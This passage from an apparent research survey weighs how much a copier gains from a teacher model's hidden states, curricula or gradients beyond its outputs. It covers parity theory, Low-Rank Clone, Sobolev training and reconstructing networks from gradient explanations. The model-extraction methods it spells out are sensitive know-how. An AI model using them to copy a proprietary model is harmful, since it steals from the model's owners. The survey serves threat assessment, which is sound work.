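The method wins in its inventors' paper but loses in the other two. Its score also varies by 3.5 points between papers, more than any margin in the earlier table. A method's inventors usually know how to tune it and rivals usually don't, so its true performance may lie somewhere between these results. Results for plain squared error on hidden states also conflict. It did worse than comparing lens readings in Gong and colleagues' tests, but Dhakal and colleagues found it 2.4 points better than feature dynamics distillation with the same size of student.

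The DeepMind runs show how easily uneven tuning can inflate a gain. The best small student trained on logits had a loss of 3.036 with a learning rate of 0.0004 and 3.005 with a learning rate of 0.0016. A researcher who tuned the learning rate for the hint method but left the logit baseline at 0.0004 would report an improvement of 0.036, seven times the real one.

The students' starting point probably matters too, but it can't explain all the results. A pretrained student already has well-developed hidden states, which could make the teacher's easier to match. But adding hidden states to logits gave no benefit in Han's experiment with an undamaged, pretrained Qwen student, and Minitron's students, which came directly from the teacher, mostly needed only logits.

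A student pruned from its teacher starts with a large advantage over a randomly initialised model. After a short training run of about 1.8 billion tokens, a model that Muralidharan and colleagues had pruned to 8 billion parameters had a validation loss of 2.062, while a randomly initialised model of about that size had a loss of 3.953. No choice of distillation loss in any of these papers makes nearly as much difference, but an outsider without the teacher's weights can't get this advantage.

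The studies also used very different amounts of data. If each of the 14,000 Dolly examples filled the 512-token limit that Dhakal and colleagues used, one pass would come to about 7 million tokens. The larger DeepMind student was trained on up to 168 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. Hidden states may help more when text is scarce, but none of the researchers tested this directly.

### Equal compute is not equal queries

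Comparing methods at equal compute makes sense when a company distills its own model, but someone copying another party's model may have plenty of compute yet be able to query the model only a limited number of times.

The training compute is roughly

$$C = n \times E \times c$$

where n is the number of tokens the teacher processes, E is the number of times the student goes through them, and c is the cost of training on one token. An equal-compute comparison fixes C, so a method with a higher c gets a smaller n or E. An equal-query comparison fixes n and lets the copier spend whatever it likes on the rest. If stolen hidden states double the cost of each training step but make every teacher-processed token more useful, a copier short of queries will happily pay.

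Guigon and colleagues count the teacher's computation as zero because its signals were already stored, but obtaining those signals is the main difficulty for someone trying to copy a model.

In this study, comparing the methods at equal compute happens to be nearly the same as comparing them at equal queries. The combined method uses 2.7% more compute per token, so it trains on about 2.6% fewer tokens. For the small student, a token in the hint phase takes only 44% as much compute as an ordinary one, so spending 5% of the compute on hints means about 6% more tokens overall, provided none of the text repeats. The result is therefore a fair test at equal queries, but only for a copier with at least 100 billion tokens, nearly as many as the 106 billion the teacher learned from.

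The hint method's gains were larger at low learning rates, where the students had not learned all they could. Its gains might also be larger with less data, which would leave students undertrained too, although learning too slowly from a lot of text is a different problem from running out of text. Even the largest of these gains was only 0.023.

The papers on instruction following are less useful for judging compute, but in one respect they are closer to the copier's situation. Dhakal and colleagues compared DistillLens with output-only losses on the same fixed text, so the teacher had the same examples to process in each case. Any gain comes from the student learning more per example, which is what the copier wants.

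Another of their comparisons suggests that access to hidden states may have made up for not being able to send the teacher extra queries. MiniLLM uses only the teacher's outputs, but it repeatedly queries the teacher to assess new text written by the student. With the smallest student, MiniLLM scored 21.32, while DistillLens, which used hidden states but only a fixed set of text, scored 21.12. Making up for those queries would be an advantage to a thief, though the evidence comes from one pair of small, old models and a rough measure of quality.

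The longer-training test by Pham and colleagues supports the same idea. Tripling the number of training passes barely helped DistiLLM, but extra information about the same examples did help. DistiLLM also generates new text for the teacher to assess during training, so the longer run probably used more queries as well as more compute, yet it still performed worse.

None of these papers measures how many queries the hidden states save, which would require tuning and training both methods on several amounts of data. We can't convert a gain of one or two ROUGE-L points at a single dataset size into a number of queries without knowing how fast the baseline improves with more data. If doubling the data would add two points to the baseline, a two-point gain from hidden states is equivalent to about twice as many queries, but it might be equivalent to far more if the baseline has stopped improving.

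### Larger students

Very few tests use students with more than a billion parameters. Among those with published hidden-state scores, Gong and colleagues used students of about 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Dhakal and colleagues used one of 1.1 billion, and Pham and colleagues used one of 1.3 billion. Kovalev and Tikhomirov used a slightly shortened 3-billion-parameter model. The 51-billion-parameter student in *Puzzle* gained only slightly from adding a hidden-state loss to the logit loss.

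All of these students started from trained weights, as did Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter student and those built with Low-Rank Clone, a method that compresses the teacher's weight matrices to create the student. The largest student trained from scratch with a hidden-state loss in any of these comparisons is DeepMind's, with 735 million parameters. Logit distillation has a much longer record at larger sizes. Peng and colleagues used it to train students of up to 6.8 billion parameters from scratch and found that larger students generally benefited more.

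Even the 7B result is a narrower test than the model's size suggests. Gong and colleagues trained that student using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. With their settings, those additions come to about 8.4 million parameters, or roughly 0.1% of the model. Training so few parameters is enough to change how a model answers instructions, but it is a poor test of whether a student can learn a large new set of skills from hidden states.

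The trend with student size is also unclear. DistillLens's lead shrank from 3.5 points with a 120-million-parameter student to 0.9 with a 1.1-billion-parameter one, and the small gain from hints in the DeepMind study also shrank as the student grew. But feature dynamics distillation did best with its largest student. The teachers, model families and tuning changed along with the sizes, so these results can't be safely extrapolated to a student with hundreds of billions of parameters.

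## What internal signals save when data is scarce

Hints barely helped the DeepMind students, which trained on about 100 billion tokens or more. Someone copying a closed model might get a thousandth of that, so the important question for them is how many fewer examples a student needs when it has access to the teacher's internals.

Answering it takes results at several dataset sizes, because a result at one size can mislead. Suppose a student's error rate is proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples, and hidden states are always worth four times as much data:

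| Examples | Error, outputs only | Error, outputs and hidden states | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 28.3% | 11.7 points |
| 1 million | 12.6% | 8.9% | 3.7 points |
| 100 million | 4.0% | 2.8% | 1.2 points |

The data saving is fourfold in every row, but the difference in error shrinks to a tenth. A small difference on a large dataset could therefore reflect a larger saving than a big difference on a small dataset. Few papers on internal matching vary the amount of data, and the largest reported savings are theoretical.

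### The parity problem

In a parity problem, each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1. Only k of the positions matter, and the learner doesn't know which. The label is the product of the numbers in those positions, so it is 1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. With d = 100 and k = 6, there are about 1.2 billion possible sets of six positions.

The problem is hard because a near miss looks no better than a random guess, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. If a learner has found five of the six positions and has the sixth wrong, the five shared positions cancel out when its prediction is multiplied by the true label. This leaves the product of two unrelated numbers, which is 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the learner is right on exactly 50% of inputs.

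Neural networks learn by gradient descent, a long series of small improvements, but here they get almost no information about which changes would help. The number of examples they need grows roughly as d raised to a power close to k.

Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so a few dozen examples are enough in principle to identify the right one. Each example also gives one linear equation about which positions matter, so Gaussian elimination can find the set quickly from about 100 independent examples, provided none of the labels is wrong.

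### What the teacher's first layer reveals

A small example shows how hidden states help. Take k = 2, with the label x₁x₂, and a teacher that calculates it from two hidden units:

$$x_1x_2 = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2) + \max(0,\,-x_1-x_2) - 1$$

| x₁ | x₂ | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
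| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The label times x₁ averages zero, so comparing position 1 alone with the label doesn't show that the position matters. But the first hidden unit times x₁ averages 0.5, as does the same unit times x₂, while the average for any irrelevant position is zero. A student with access to this unit can therefore check each position separately instead of searching through combinations.

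Gupta and Karmalkar (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction*, turn this into a training method with two stages:

1. A fixed random matrix mixes the hidden states of the teacher's first layer down to the student's width, and the student's first layer trains to match the result.
2. The student then trains on the finished teacher's outputs.

In deeper networks, the first stage works through several layers from the bottom up. FitNets instead learns its map and applies it to the student's states. A random mix can destroy the signal, as in the example above, where adding the two hidden units gives only the label plus one. The proof avoids this by giving paired units opposite signs.

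For a fixed level of accuracy, the informal version of their theorem compares

$$n_{\text{outputs}} \ge \text{const}\times d^{\,k-1} \qquad\text{with}\qquad n_{\text{curriculum}} \approx 2^{O(k)}\times\text{poly}(d)$$

where poly(d) is a power of d that does not depend on k. With d = 100 and k = 6, the first expression is 10 billion times an unknown constant, and doubling d multiplies it by 32. The curriculum is cheaper because it splits the search in two. The first stage picks out the 6 relevant positions from 100, and the second only has to choose among the 64 possible subsets of those 6.

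The formal theorem is weaker, guaranteeing only that learning from outputs takes at least on the order of d^min(2c, k−1) examples if the teacher's loss is about d^(−c). This bound reaches the full 10 billion only when the teacher's loss is down to about 0.00001. With a loss of about 0.01, it falls to 10,000, which doesn't show a saving because the curriculum's first stage alone needs something like (kd)², or 360,000. The bound depends on the teacher's loss because an imperfect teacher's mistakes can reveal the relevant positions. If its outputs have a correlation of size ε with one of them, about 1/ε² examples are enough to detect it.

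Gupta and Karmalkar also tested the method with d = 100 and k = 6, using a teacher with 50,000 hidden units and a student with 100. The student used 500,000 examples in the first stage and had learned the task well by one million. A student that saw only outputs showed no significant improvement after two million. This fits the theory, but the experiment shows only that the saving is at least about twofold, because training stopped before the output-only student succeeded. A small transformer with 4 attention heads, learning from one with 32, also did much better with the curriculum than with outputs alone.

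### Easier targets from other sources

A student can also get this kind of help from a teacher's outputs, without its hidden states. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024), Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues trained students on the outputs of a checkpoint saved partway through the teacher's training, then on those of the finished teacher. They prove a similar saving, with the amount of data needed for a fixed accuracy growing like 2ᵏd².

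The teacher learned the six-position task rather suddenly, after about 10 million examples. While it was learning, its outputs correlated with each of the six relevant positions individually, but these correlations faded once it had mastered the task. The student reached 100% accuracy with a checkpoint from 10.2 million examples, but not with checkpoints from 9.7 million or 10.8 million. Hidden states have an advantage over outputs because they still reveal the positions after the teacher has finished training.

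Panigrahi and colleagues also sharpened the teacher's probabilities until they were almost plain labels, so the student gained very little from the probabilities of wrong answers. This suggests that even text sampled from the right checkpoint could help a copier, although they didn't test sampled text. Some of OpenAI's outside assessors have access to checkpoints, but customers don't.

For large language models, a written chain of thought may help the student in much the same way as hidden states, in which case hidden states would add less for a copier who already has the teacher's full reasoning. A student trained only on the answer to a long calculation gets little credit for being nearly right, while the written steps break the problem into easier ones.

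More fundamentally, the parity result doesn't directly measure a saving in queries, because it counts fresh examples for a student that uses each one once. A copier can train on the same examples many times or use a different algorithm. In the noiseless parity problem, a copier with about 100 labels can find the answer by solving linear equations, without the hidden states. Barak and colleagues also found that networks trained repeatedly on a small fixed set could suddenly start to generalise long after memorising it. Part of what the hidden states save is therefore computation, which a copier may have plenty of.

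### The same curriculum on language

Gupta and Karmalkar then moved to BERT-style models, which fill in masked words. One test used artificial sentences generated from a fixed set of grammar rules. The teacher's hidden states had 256 numbers each and the student's had 64. Each student trained for 6,000 steps of 512 sentences, or about 3 million sentences in total. A student that spent the first 2,700 steps matching three layers in turn did better than one trained on outputs for all 6,000. But a student that spent those 2,700 steps matching only the last hidden layer did worse than the one trained on outputs. Gupta and Karmalkar suspect that its lower layers adapted too closely to the teacher's upper ones. A thief with hidden states from only the top of a model might have the same problem.

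They repeated the comparison with 4,000 and 8,000 steps, and the curriculum did better both times. These runs come close to showing how the results vary with the amount of data, but the number of curriculum stages changed along with the number of steps, so they don't isolate the effect of data.

In the other test, which used Wikipedia, a 12-layer teacher with 768 numbers per hidden state taught a 12-layer student with 256. The student trained on the teacher's hidden states for 7,500 of its 24,000 steps and was clearly more accurate than a student trained on outputs. The paper gives two conflicting batch sizes, so the run used either about 3 million or about 6 million passages.

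But the output-only baseline was probably weak, because Gupta and Karmalkar set the temperature on the Wikipedia outputs to 10⁻²⁰, which leaves only the teacher's top choice for each word. The student therefore never learned that "sofa" was a more plausible answer than "moon". This makes the test more relevant to copiers who would otherwise have only text, but it can't show how much hidden states add to full logits.

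### Small real datasets

To be useful when data is scarce, hidden states have to save more data than the teacher's outputs alone, which can save a lot. In the speech experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a student trained on the teacher's probabilities came close to full performance with 3% of the examples.

The early results are mixed. Zagoruyko and Komodakis fine-tuned image classifiers on a set of bird pictures and a set of indoor scenes, each with about 5,000 images. Attention transfer matched logit distillation on one set and did about one percentage point better on the other. Patient distillation of BERT did better than logit distillation on MNLI, which has about 393,000 training examples, but worse on a paraphrase task with about 3,700, although it helped slightly on another small task. If hidden states reliably mattered more when data was scarce, patient distillation should have done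 better on the paraphrase task. However, these are different tasks, and a proper test would shrink the dataset for a single task.

A newer paper also leaves the question open. In *AfroXLMR-Comet* (2025), Raju and colleagues distilled a 560-million-parameter model for African languages into one with 69 million parameters, training the student to match the teacher's logits and an averaged attention map from its last layer. The data ranged from about 52,000 passages for Yoruba to 250,000 for Swahili, and they used 80% of it for training. On a tweet sentiment test, the student averaged 65.3 and the teacher 73.2. They compared the student with larger models in the same family but not with a student trained on logits alone, so the results don't show what the attention map contributed.

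Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EGAD*, come closer to separating the signals. They used about 12,500 instructions with answers, and matched hidden states and attention only on tokens where the teacher was relatively uncertain. They then removed one part of the method at a time from a 2.7-billion-parameter student with a 13-billion-parameter teacher:

| Part removed | Loss in ROUGE-L across five tests |
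| --- | --- |
| Moving from easy tokens to hard ones during training | 0.8 to 1.2 points |
| Adjusting the temperature for each token | 0.5 to 0.7 points |
| Treating uncertain tokens differently, with extra internal matching | 0.3 to 0.4 points |

The internal signals were in the part that mattered least, and the other two parts need only logits. But Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the last version dropped internal matching or applied it to every token. If it applied matching to every token, the result doesn't measure the value of hidden states. They also tested only one amount of data.

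### Low-Rank Clone

*A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an apparently far larger saving. Its method, Low-Rank Clone, produced a 1.7-billion-parameter student from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct using 20 billion tokens. The student averaged 64.98 on nine language tests, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 63.17 after training on 36 trillion tokens, 1,800 times as many.

Almost all of the student's weights come directly from the teacher's. For each of the teacher's weight matrices, training finds a smaller matrix that compresses it:

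$$W_{\text{student}} = W_{\text{teacher}}\,W_{\text{projection}}$$

In this student, a typical MLP matrix shrinks from 11,008 × 2,048 to 11,008 × 1,200. Training adjusts the 2.5 million entries of a projection, which is applied to the teacher's weights to produce the smaller matrix's 13.2 million entries. Apart from the projections, training changes only the normalisation scales, which are less than 1% of the trainable parameters.

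Hao and colleagues train the student on the sum of three losses: logit distillation, next-token prediction, and a loss on hidden states that they call activation clone. At every layer, activation clone compares the student's and teacher's queries, keys and values, the "gate" and "up" activations inside the MLP, and the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. The projections also convert the teacher's block outputs to the student's width, so the method needs no separate learned map.

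The 1,800-fold figure reflects several advantages besides the use of activations. Hao and colleagues list no teacher for Qwen3-1.7B, which had to learn from text what the student inherited through its weights. The 20-billion-token count also excludes the teacher's training, which used up to 18 trillion tokens for the Qwen2.5 family. The table shows that the ratio falls quickly against fairer baselines. The averages again cover nine tests.

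| Baseline | What the baseline gets from a teacher | Average, baseline and Low-Rank Clone | Tokens, baseline and Low-Rank Clone | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None listed | 63.2 and 65.0 | 36 trillion and 20 billion | 1,800 |
| Minitron-4B | Pruned weights and logits | 68.3 and 70.3 | 94 billion and 18 billion | 5.2 |
| Sheared-Llama-2.7B | Pruned weights | 52.5 and 52.7 | 50 billion and 10 billion | 5 |

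The Sheared-Llama row is the cleanest comparison because both students came from Llama-2-7B and used text from the same collection, whereas Minitron had a different teacher. Once the baseline also starts from the teacher's weights, the ratio falls from 1,800 to 5. That 5 still includes the benefit of logits and of compressing the weights instead of cutting parts out.

To isolate the effect of the activations, Hao and colleagues removed the activation loss and kept everything else the same, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the teacher and 2.5 billion tokens. The student trained with the activation loss reached a training loss of 3.0 in less than half the time it took the student trained without it. They measured time rather than tokens, but dropping the activation loss should make each step slightly faster, so the student without it must have processed at least twice as many tokens to reach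 the same point.

So the activations saved, at best estimate, a factor of two or a little more. A loss of 3.0 is also an early point in training, since the full method reached about 2.64 by the end. By then, the advantage from matching attention had mostly disappeared. Removing the loss term on queries or keys even improved the final loss slightly, from 2.639 to 2.630 and 2.629 respectively. The benefit of matching the MLP lasted longer, and removing the "gate" term alone raised the final loss to 2.677. Hao and colleagues argue that this is because MLPs hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

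The comparison may not apply to an outsider, because the student's weights were compressed versions of the teacher's, which made the teacher's activations unusually easy to reproduce. Hao and colleagues also had to use a simpler version of the method, with some projections shared, because the full version became unstable without the activation loss.

Low-Rank Clone also reached a loss of 3.0 about 2.7 times faster than a version of TinyBERT for Llama models, which matched the teacher's attention but started from random weights. Part of that speedup came from processing more tokens per second (84,000 against 65,000), so Low-Rank Clone needed roughly half as many tokens.

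Choosing better text had an effect of similar size. Another student averaged 62.48 when trained on 10 billion tokens selected for educational quality, slightly more than the 62.12 it reached with 20 billion from a broader mix. A copier can select prompts this way without seeing any of the teacher's internals.

The headline comparison also does not show that the student matched Qwen3-1.7B in general. On four of the tests, the order reversed when the models saw five worked examples before each question, with Qwen averaging 63.40 and the student 62.23. Qwen led by more than five points on MMLU alone. Hao and colleagues left out mathematics and coding, where training after the main phase makes a large difference. These are among the abilities that someone copying a frontier model would most want.

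### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would train one student to match only the teacher's outputs and another to match its hidden states as well, then measure how many times more teacher-processed tokens the first needs to reach the same score. It should compare them at several scores, because the saving may change as the students improve. Researchers have varied the amount of data in this way when matching gradients in small image classifiers, but not when matching the hidden states of large language models.

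Comparing errors at one dataset size doesn't show how much data a method saves. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "distillation efficiency ratio", which divides the excess error of a student trained on true labels by that of a student trained on a teacher's labels. Excess error is error above the best the student could achieve with unlimited data. A ratio of 2 means the teacher's labels halve the excess error. If that error falls as n^(−1/4), as in the earlier example, halving it takes 16 times as much data. The analysis covers only linear regression and the teacher's outputs, but subtracting the student's minimum error would also be useful for internal signals, since a small student may never match its teacher however much data it gets.

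Both students should start from the same weights, and those weights should not come from the teacher. Low-Rank Clone's results show that the effect of inherited weights can easily outweigh all others. Random weights and a public model from another family would be the starting points most relevant to theft.

The students should see identical inputs and outputs. The comparison would be worth running twice, once with sampled text as the baseline and once with full logits.

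The researchers should not fix training time, since a copier may have compute to spare. They should tune the learning rate and the number of passes through the examples separately for each student at every dataset size. With small datasets, they would also need several runs at each size, each using a different random sample of the data, to tell a real saving from a lucky selection of examples.

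## What gradients add: matching how a model's outputs change with its inputs

A teacher's outputs and hidden states show how it handled one particular input, while gradients show how its answer would have changed if that input had been slightly different. A student that learns from gradients therefore gets some information about inputs the teacher never processed, so it could learn more from each query.

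### The Jacobian

Take a function with two inputs and two outputs:

$$y_1 = x_1x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_1 + 3x_2$$

At the point (2, 5), the outputs are 10 and 17, and the Jacobian is:

| Output | Change per unit of x₁ | Change per unit of x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| y₁ | 5 | 2 |
| y₂ | 1 | 3 |

Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises y₁ by 0.05 and y₂ by 0.01. Each row is the gradient of one output.

The size of a Jacobian depends only on the number of inputs and outputs, so a wide, shallow network and a narrow, deep one have Jacobians of the same size if they do the same task. Rotating a network's hidden states doesn't change its Jacobian. Gradient matching therefore avoids the coordinate problems of hidden-state matching, provided both networks take the same inputs.

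Gradients can reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model. For example, a linear function of d inputs has d weights and a constant. A query that returns only the function's value gives one equation, so finding all the unknowns takes d + 1 queries. If the query also returns the gradient, one query is enough, because the gradient is the list of weights and the constant can then be calculated from the value. For a picture of 28 × 28 pixels, that means one query instead of 785.

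Many neural networks are linear in pieces. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes it on unchanged otherwise, so a network of such units follows one linear function until some unit switches on or off. A single gradient query determines the whole piece around a point. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, point out that this would cut the number of examples needed by a factor of d + 1, where d is the number of inputs, if the pieces were independent. The pieces share weights, so they aren't independent, and the factor is an intuition rather than a prediction.

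### Sobolev training

Czarnecki and colleagues add the error in the gradients to the ordinary error in the outputs. With T for the teacher and S for the student, the version for a single output is

$$L = \sum_i \Big[(S(x_i)-T(x_i))^2 + \lVert\nabla S(x_i)-\nabla T(x_i)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Sobolev training is named after Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions includes the distance between their derivatives. Each training step takes more computation than usual because the trainer has to calculate how the student's gradient depends on the student's weights, which is a second derivative.

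Computing the full Jacobian takes a lot of compute when there are many outputs, so the trainer matches a random projection of it. At each step, the trainer draws a random vector v of length one, with one entry per output, and differentiates the sum of the outputs weighted by those entries. If v is (0.6, 0.8) in the example above, the projection is 0.6 × (5, 2) + 0.8 × (1, 3) = (3.8, 3.6). Each projection takes one backward pass, however many outputs there are. Averaged over many draws, the squared error in the projection is proportional to the squared error in the full Jacobian.

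They first tried the method on seven standard test functions of two variables, with 20, 100 or 10,000 training points. It greatly reduced the test error on six of them, often by orders of magnitude. The advantage was larger with fewer points but persisted with 10,000.

The exception was Ackley's function, which has a very bumpy surface. A gradient describes a function only very close to one point, where the slope can differ from the overall trend. For example, x + 0.01 sin(1,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. A student that matches the slope of such a function at a few points can end up with a worse overall fit.

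Czarnecki and colleagues also copied agents that play Atari games into smaller student networks, using up to 100,000 recorded frames. Students trained with gradients chose the teacher's preferred action more often on new frames, especially when they had few frames to learn from. The gain was small in Pong, where most actions make no difference because the ball is far away. These tests measured how closely the students matched the teacher, not how well they played.

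### Getting gradients from noisy inputs

A student can match a teacher's outputs without matching its gradients. For example, a teacher that computes x₁x₂ outputs 10 at the point (2, 5), where its gradient is (5, 2). A linear student with gradient (4, 2) can also output 10 there, so its output loss at that point is zero even though its gradient is wrong.

This also happens in large models. SDXL-Lightning is a fast image generator distilled from a slower one, SDXL. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) compares the two and reports cases where the output errors were similar but the normalised Jacobian errors were 1.03 and 182.5.

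Adding noise to the inputs exposes the mismatch. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, showed that training on noisy inputs is nearly the same as matching gradients. Let D = T − S be the difference between the two models' outputs, and add to every entry of the input independent random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². For small noise ξ,

$$D(x+\xi) \approx D(x) + \xi\cdot\nabla D(x)$$

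Squaring the right-hand side gives D², a term proportional to ξ, and (ξ · ∇D)². The middle term averages to zero because the noise does. The last one averages to σ² times the squared length of ∇D, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(T(x+\xi)-S(x+\xi))^2\big] \approx (T(x)-S(x))^2 + \sigma^2\lVert\nabla T(x)-\nabla S(x)\rVert^2$$

In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the student's loss from zero to about 0.01, which is σ² times the squared gap between (5, 2) and (4, 2).

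For curved functions, the remaining error includes a term of order σ², the same order as the gradient term, although Srinivas and Fleuret describe the error as being of order σ⁴. This term comes from a second-order expansion and equals σ² D(x) times the sum of D's second derivatives. It vanishes when the outputs already match, and for ReLU networks as long as the noise doesn't push the input into another linear piece. Most current language models use smooth units, so for them the identity holds best late in training, when the outputs are closest to matching.

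A copier who sees only outputs can get gradient information by sending the teacher slightly altered inputs, provided the outputs are precise numbers and not just labels or text. Each altered input lets the copier estimate the slope in one direction, so estimating a whole gradient takes one extra query per input dimension.

Random directions are also a poor choice when d is large. In a small colour photograph with 3,072 numbers, a random direction captures on average 1/3,072 of a gradient's squared length. In *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that adding random noise to the input barely brought a student's Jacobian closer to its teachers', but changing the input along the gradient of one of the teachers' outputs did bring it closer. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, the student's accuracy was 80.5% with ordinary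 distillation, 80.4% with random noise and 81.9% with gradient-guided changes. On the easier CIFAR-10, neither kind of change improved accuracy.

The student's Jacobian still moved closer to the teachers' when Nam and colleagues took the directions from another network that they had trained in the same way. So a copier may not need the access to the teachers' gradients that the noise was meant to replace. It could perhaps use its own model to choose informative changes to the inputs, though a good substitute for a frontier model would be harder to find.

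### How much data gradient matching saves

Srinivas and Fleuret measured the effect of matching gradients at several dataset sizes. A nine-layer classifier trained on all of CIFAR-100 taught a four-layer student. To save computation, they matched only the gradient of the correct class's output. Every student in the table also learned from the correct labels. The last column is an estimate, interpolated from the second column, of how many times more images a student would need to reach the same accuracy without gradient matching.

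| Images per class | Accuracy with outputs | Accuracy with outputs and gradients | Equivalent increase in images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.1% | 13.8% | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 27.0% | 33.4% | 1.9 times |
| 10 | 33.9% | 39.6% | 2.1 times |
| 50 | 46.5% | 49.5% | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 1.5 times |
| 500 | 56.7% | 54.6% | 0.6 times |

At best, matching gradients helped about as much as doubling the data, and it reduced accuracy when data was plentiful. The small student may have lacked the capacity to match both the teacher's outputs and its gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret emphasise that a student trained with gradients on a fifth of the data nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary training on all of it (52.4% against 54.3%), but most of that benefit came from matching the teacher's outputs.

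Their other experiment was on transfer learning, in which a model trained on one dataset helps another model learn a different one. The teacher was a 34-layer network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The student, an untrained nine-layer network of a different design, had to sort about 6,000 pictures of indoor scenes into 67 classes. It had two sets of outputs, one trained on the scene labels and the other on the teacher's ImageNet predictions for the same pictures.

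| Training signal besides labels | 5 images per class | 25 images per class | All images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.6% | 35.2% | 59.3% |
| Outputs | 17.1% | 45.1% | 65.2% |
| Outputs and gradients | 17.9% | 45.3% | 66.0% |
| Outputs and attention maps | 16.5% | 46.0% | 67.2% |
| Outputs, attention maps and gradients | 18.0% | 47.3% | 67.3% |
| None, but the student starts from ImageNet weights | 25.9% | 57.7% | 71.4% |

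Matching gradients added between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points, and starting from trained weights helped far more. The results are averages of only two runs, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

In this experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret matched the gradient of the largest entry in an attention map inside the network, which an outsider who sees only outputs couldn't do. They had first tried to match output gradients in these deeper networks, but training did not reduce the gradient loss. They suspect that second derivatives shrink towards zero as they pass through many layers. Matching the attention gradient worked well only near the input. Training reduced the gradient loss by 26% at the shallowest layer they tried and by 1% at the deepest.

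### Copying a model from its explanations

Some services might return gradients deliberately, to explain a model's decisions. A bank's customer, for example, may want to know why a model rejected a loan application. A common form of explanation is the saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The simplest saliency map is the gradient. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that such explanations can be used to reconstruct the model.

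Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\max(A_i\cdot x,\,0)$$

Take f = 3 max(x₁, 0) + 2 max(x₂, 0). When x₂ is positive, the gradient is (0, 2) if x₁ is negative and (3, 2) if x₁ is positive. The difference, (3, 0), is exactly the first unit's contribution. The attacker can find such jumps as follows:

1. Pick a random line through the input space.
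2. Use binary search to find a place where the gradient changes, repeatedly halving an interval whose ends have different gradients.
3. Record the difference between the gradients on either side, and repeat until every unit has turned up.

The jump alone doesn't show which side the unit is active on, because 3 max(−x₁, 0) would produce the same jump. Another 2h ordinary queries determine the active side for all the units.

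The algorithm needs on the order of h log h queries in total, however many inputs the network has. An attack that uses only ordinary queries needs at least on the order of d × h, because the network has that many weights and each query returns one number. An attacker without gradients can run the same algorithm by estimating each gradient from small changes to the input, which multiplies the number of queries by about d. The proof also requires the hidden units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so the network can't have more hidden units than inputs.

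For more realistic networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy on the original's outputs and gradients together. The copy had the same architecture as the original, and the queries were ordinary images.

| Model copied | Dataset | Reduction in queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One layer | MNIST digits | 1,000-fold |
| Two layers | MNIST digits | 100-fold |
| Small convolutional network | MNIST digits | 100-fold |
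| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 photographs | At least 100-fold |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 10-fold |

The saving shrank as the models became more complex, but depended little on the difficulty of the task. Blurring the gradients by averaging them over several noisy copies of an input made practically no difference to the saving.

The advantage of gradients was less robust to a wrong guess about the architecture. Gradients still cut the number of queries by a factor of 10 when a VGG11 copied a ResNet-18, but helped very little when a ResNet-18 copied a VGG11. The advantage grew when the queries were random noise instead of images. The copy of the small MNIST network then reached 84% accuracy from 10 gradient queries, compared with 71% from 10,000 ordinary ones.

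These ratios count queries, but a gradient query returns much more data than an ordinary one. Copying the small convolutional network for MNIST to 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries or 1,000 ordinary ones. The 10 gradients contain 7,840 numbers (784 each), and the 1,000 ordinary answers contain 10,000 (10 class probabilities each). The attacker therefore needs far fewer queries but nearly as many numbers, or more numbers if each query returns a gradient for every class.

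A later attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier suggests a similar saving for larger networks. The attack, MEGEX, generates its own inputs. With gradients, it reached 81.1% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while a comparable attack without them took 20 million (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026, *SoK*). *SoK* covers 13 studies that used explanations to help copy models. The target models worked on images, tabular data or graphs, and none was a language model.

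### Derivatives with respect to words

A language model's input is a list of tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. Trainers therefore take derivatives with respect to the tokens' embeddings, the vectors the model first converts them into. These vectors can vary continuously, even though only certain values correspond to real tokens.

The full Jacobian is far too big to use. When Llama 3 8B predicts one next token, it outputs 128,256 logits, and each input token starts as a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the Jacobian has about 525 million entries per input token. For a 1,000-token prompt, that is 525 billion entries, or about a terabyte at two bytes each. Computing them one row at a time would take 128,256 backward passes. Someone with the output matrix would need only 4,096, one for each number in the final normalised hidden state, but that is still a lot of work for one prediction.

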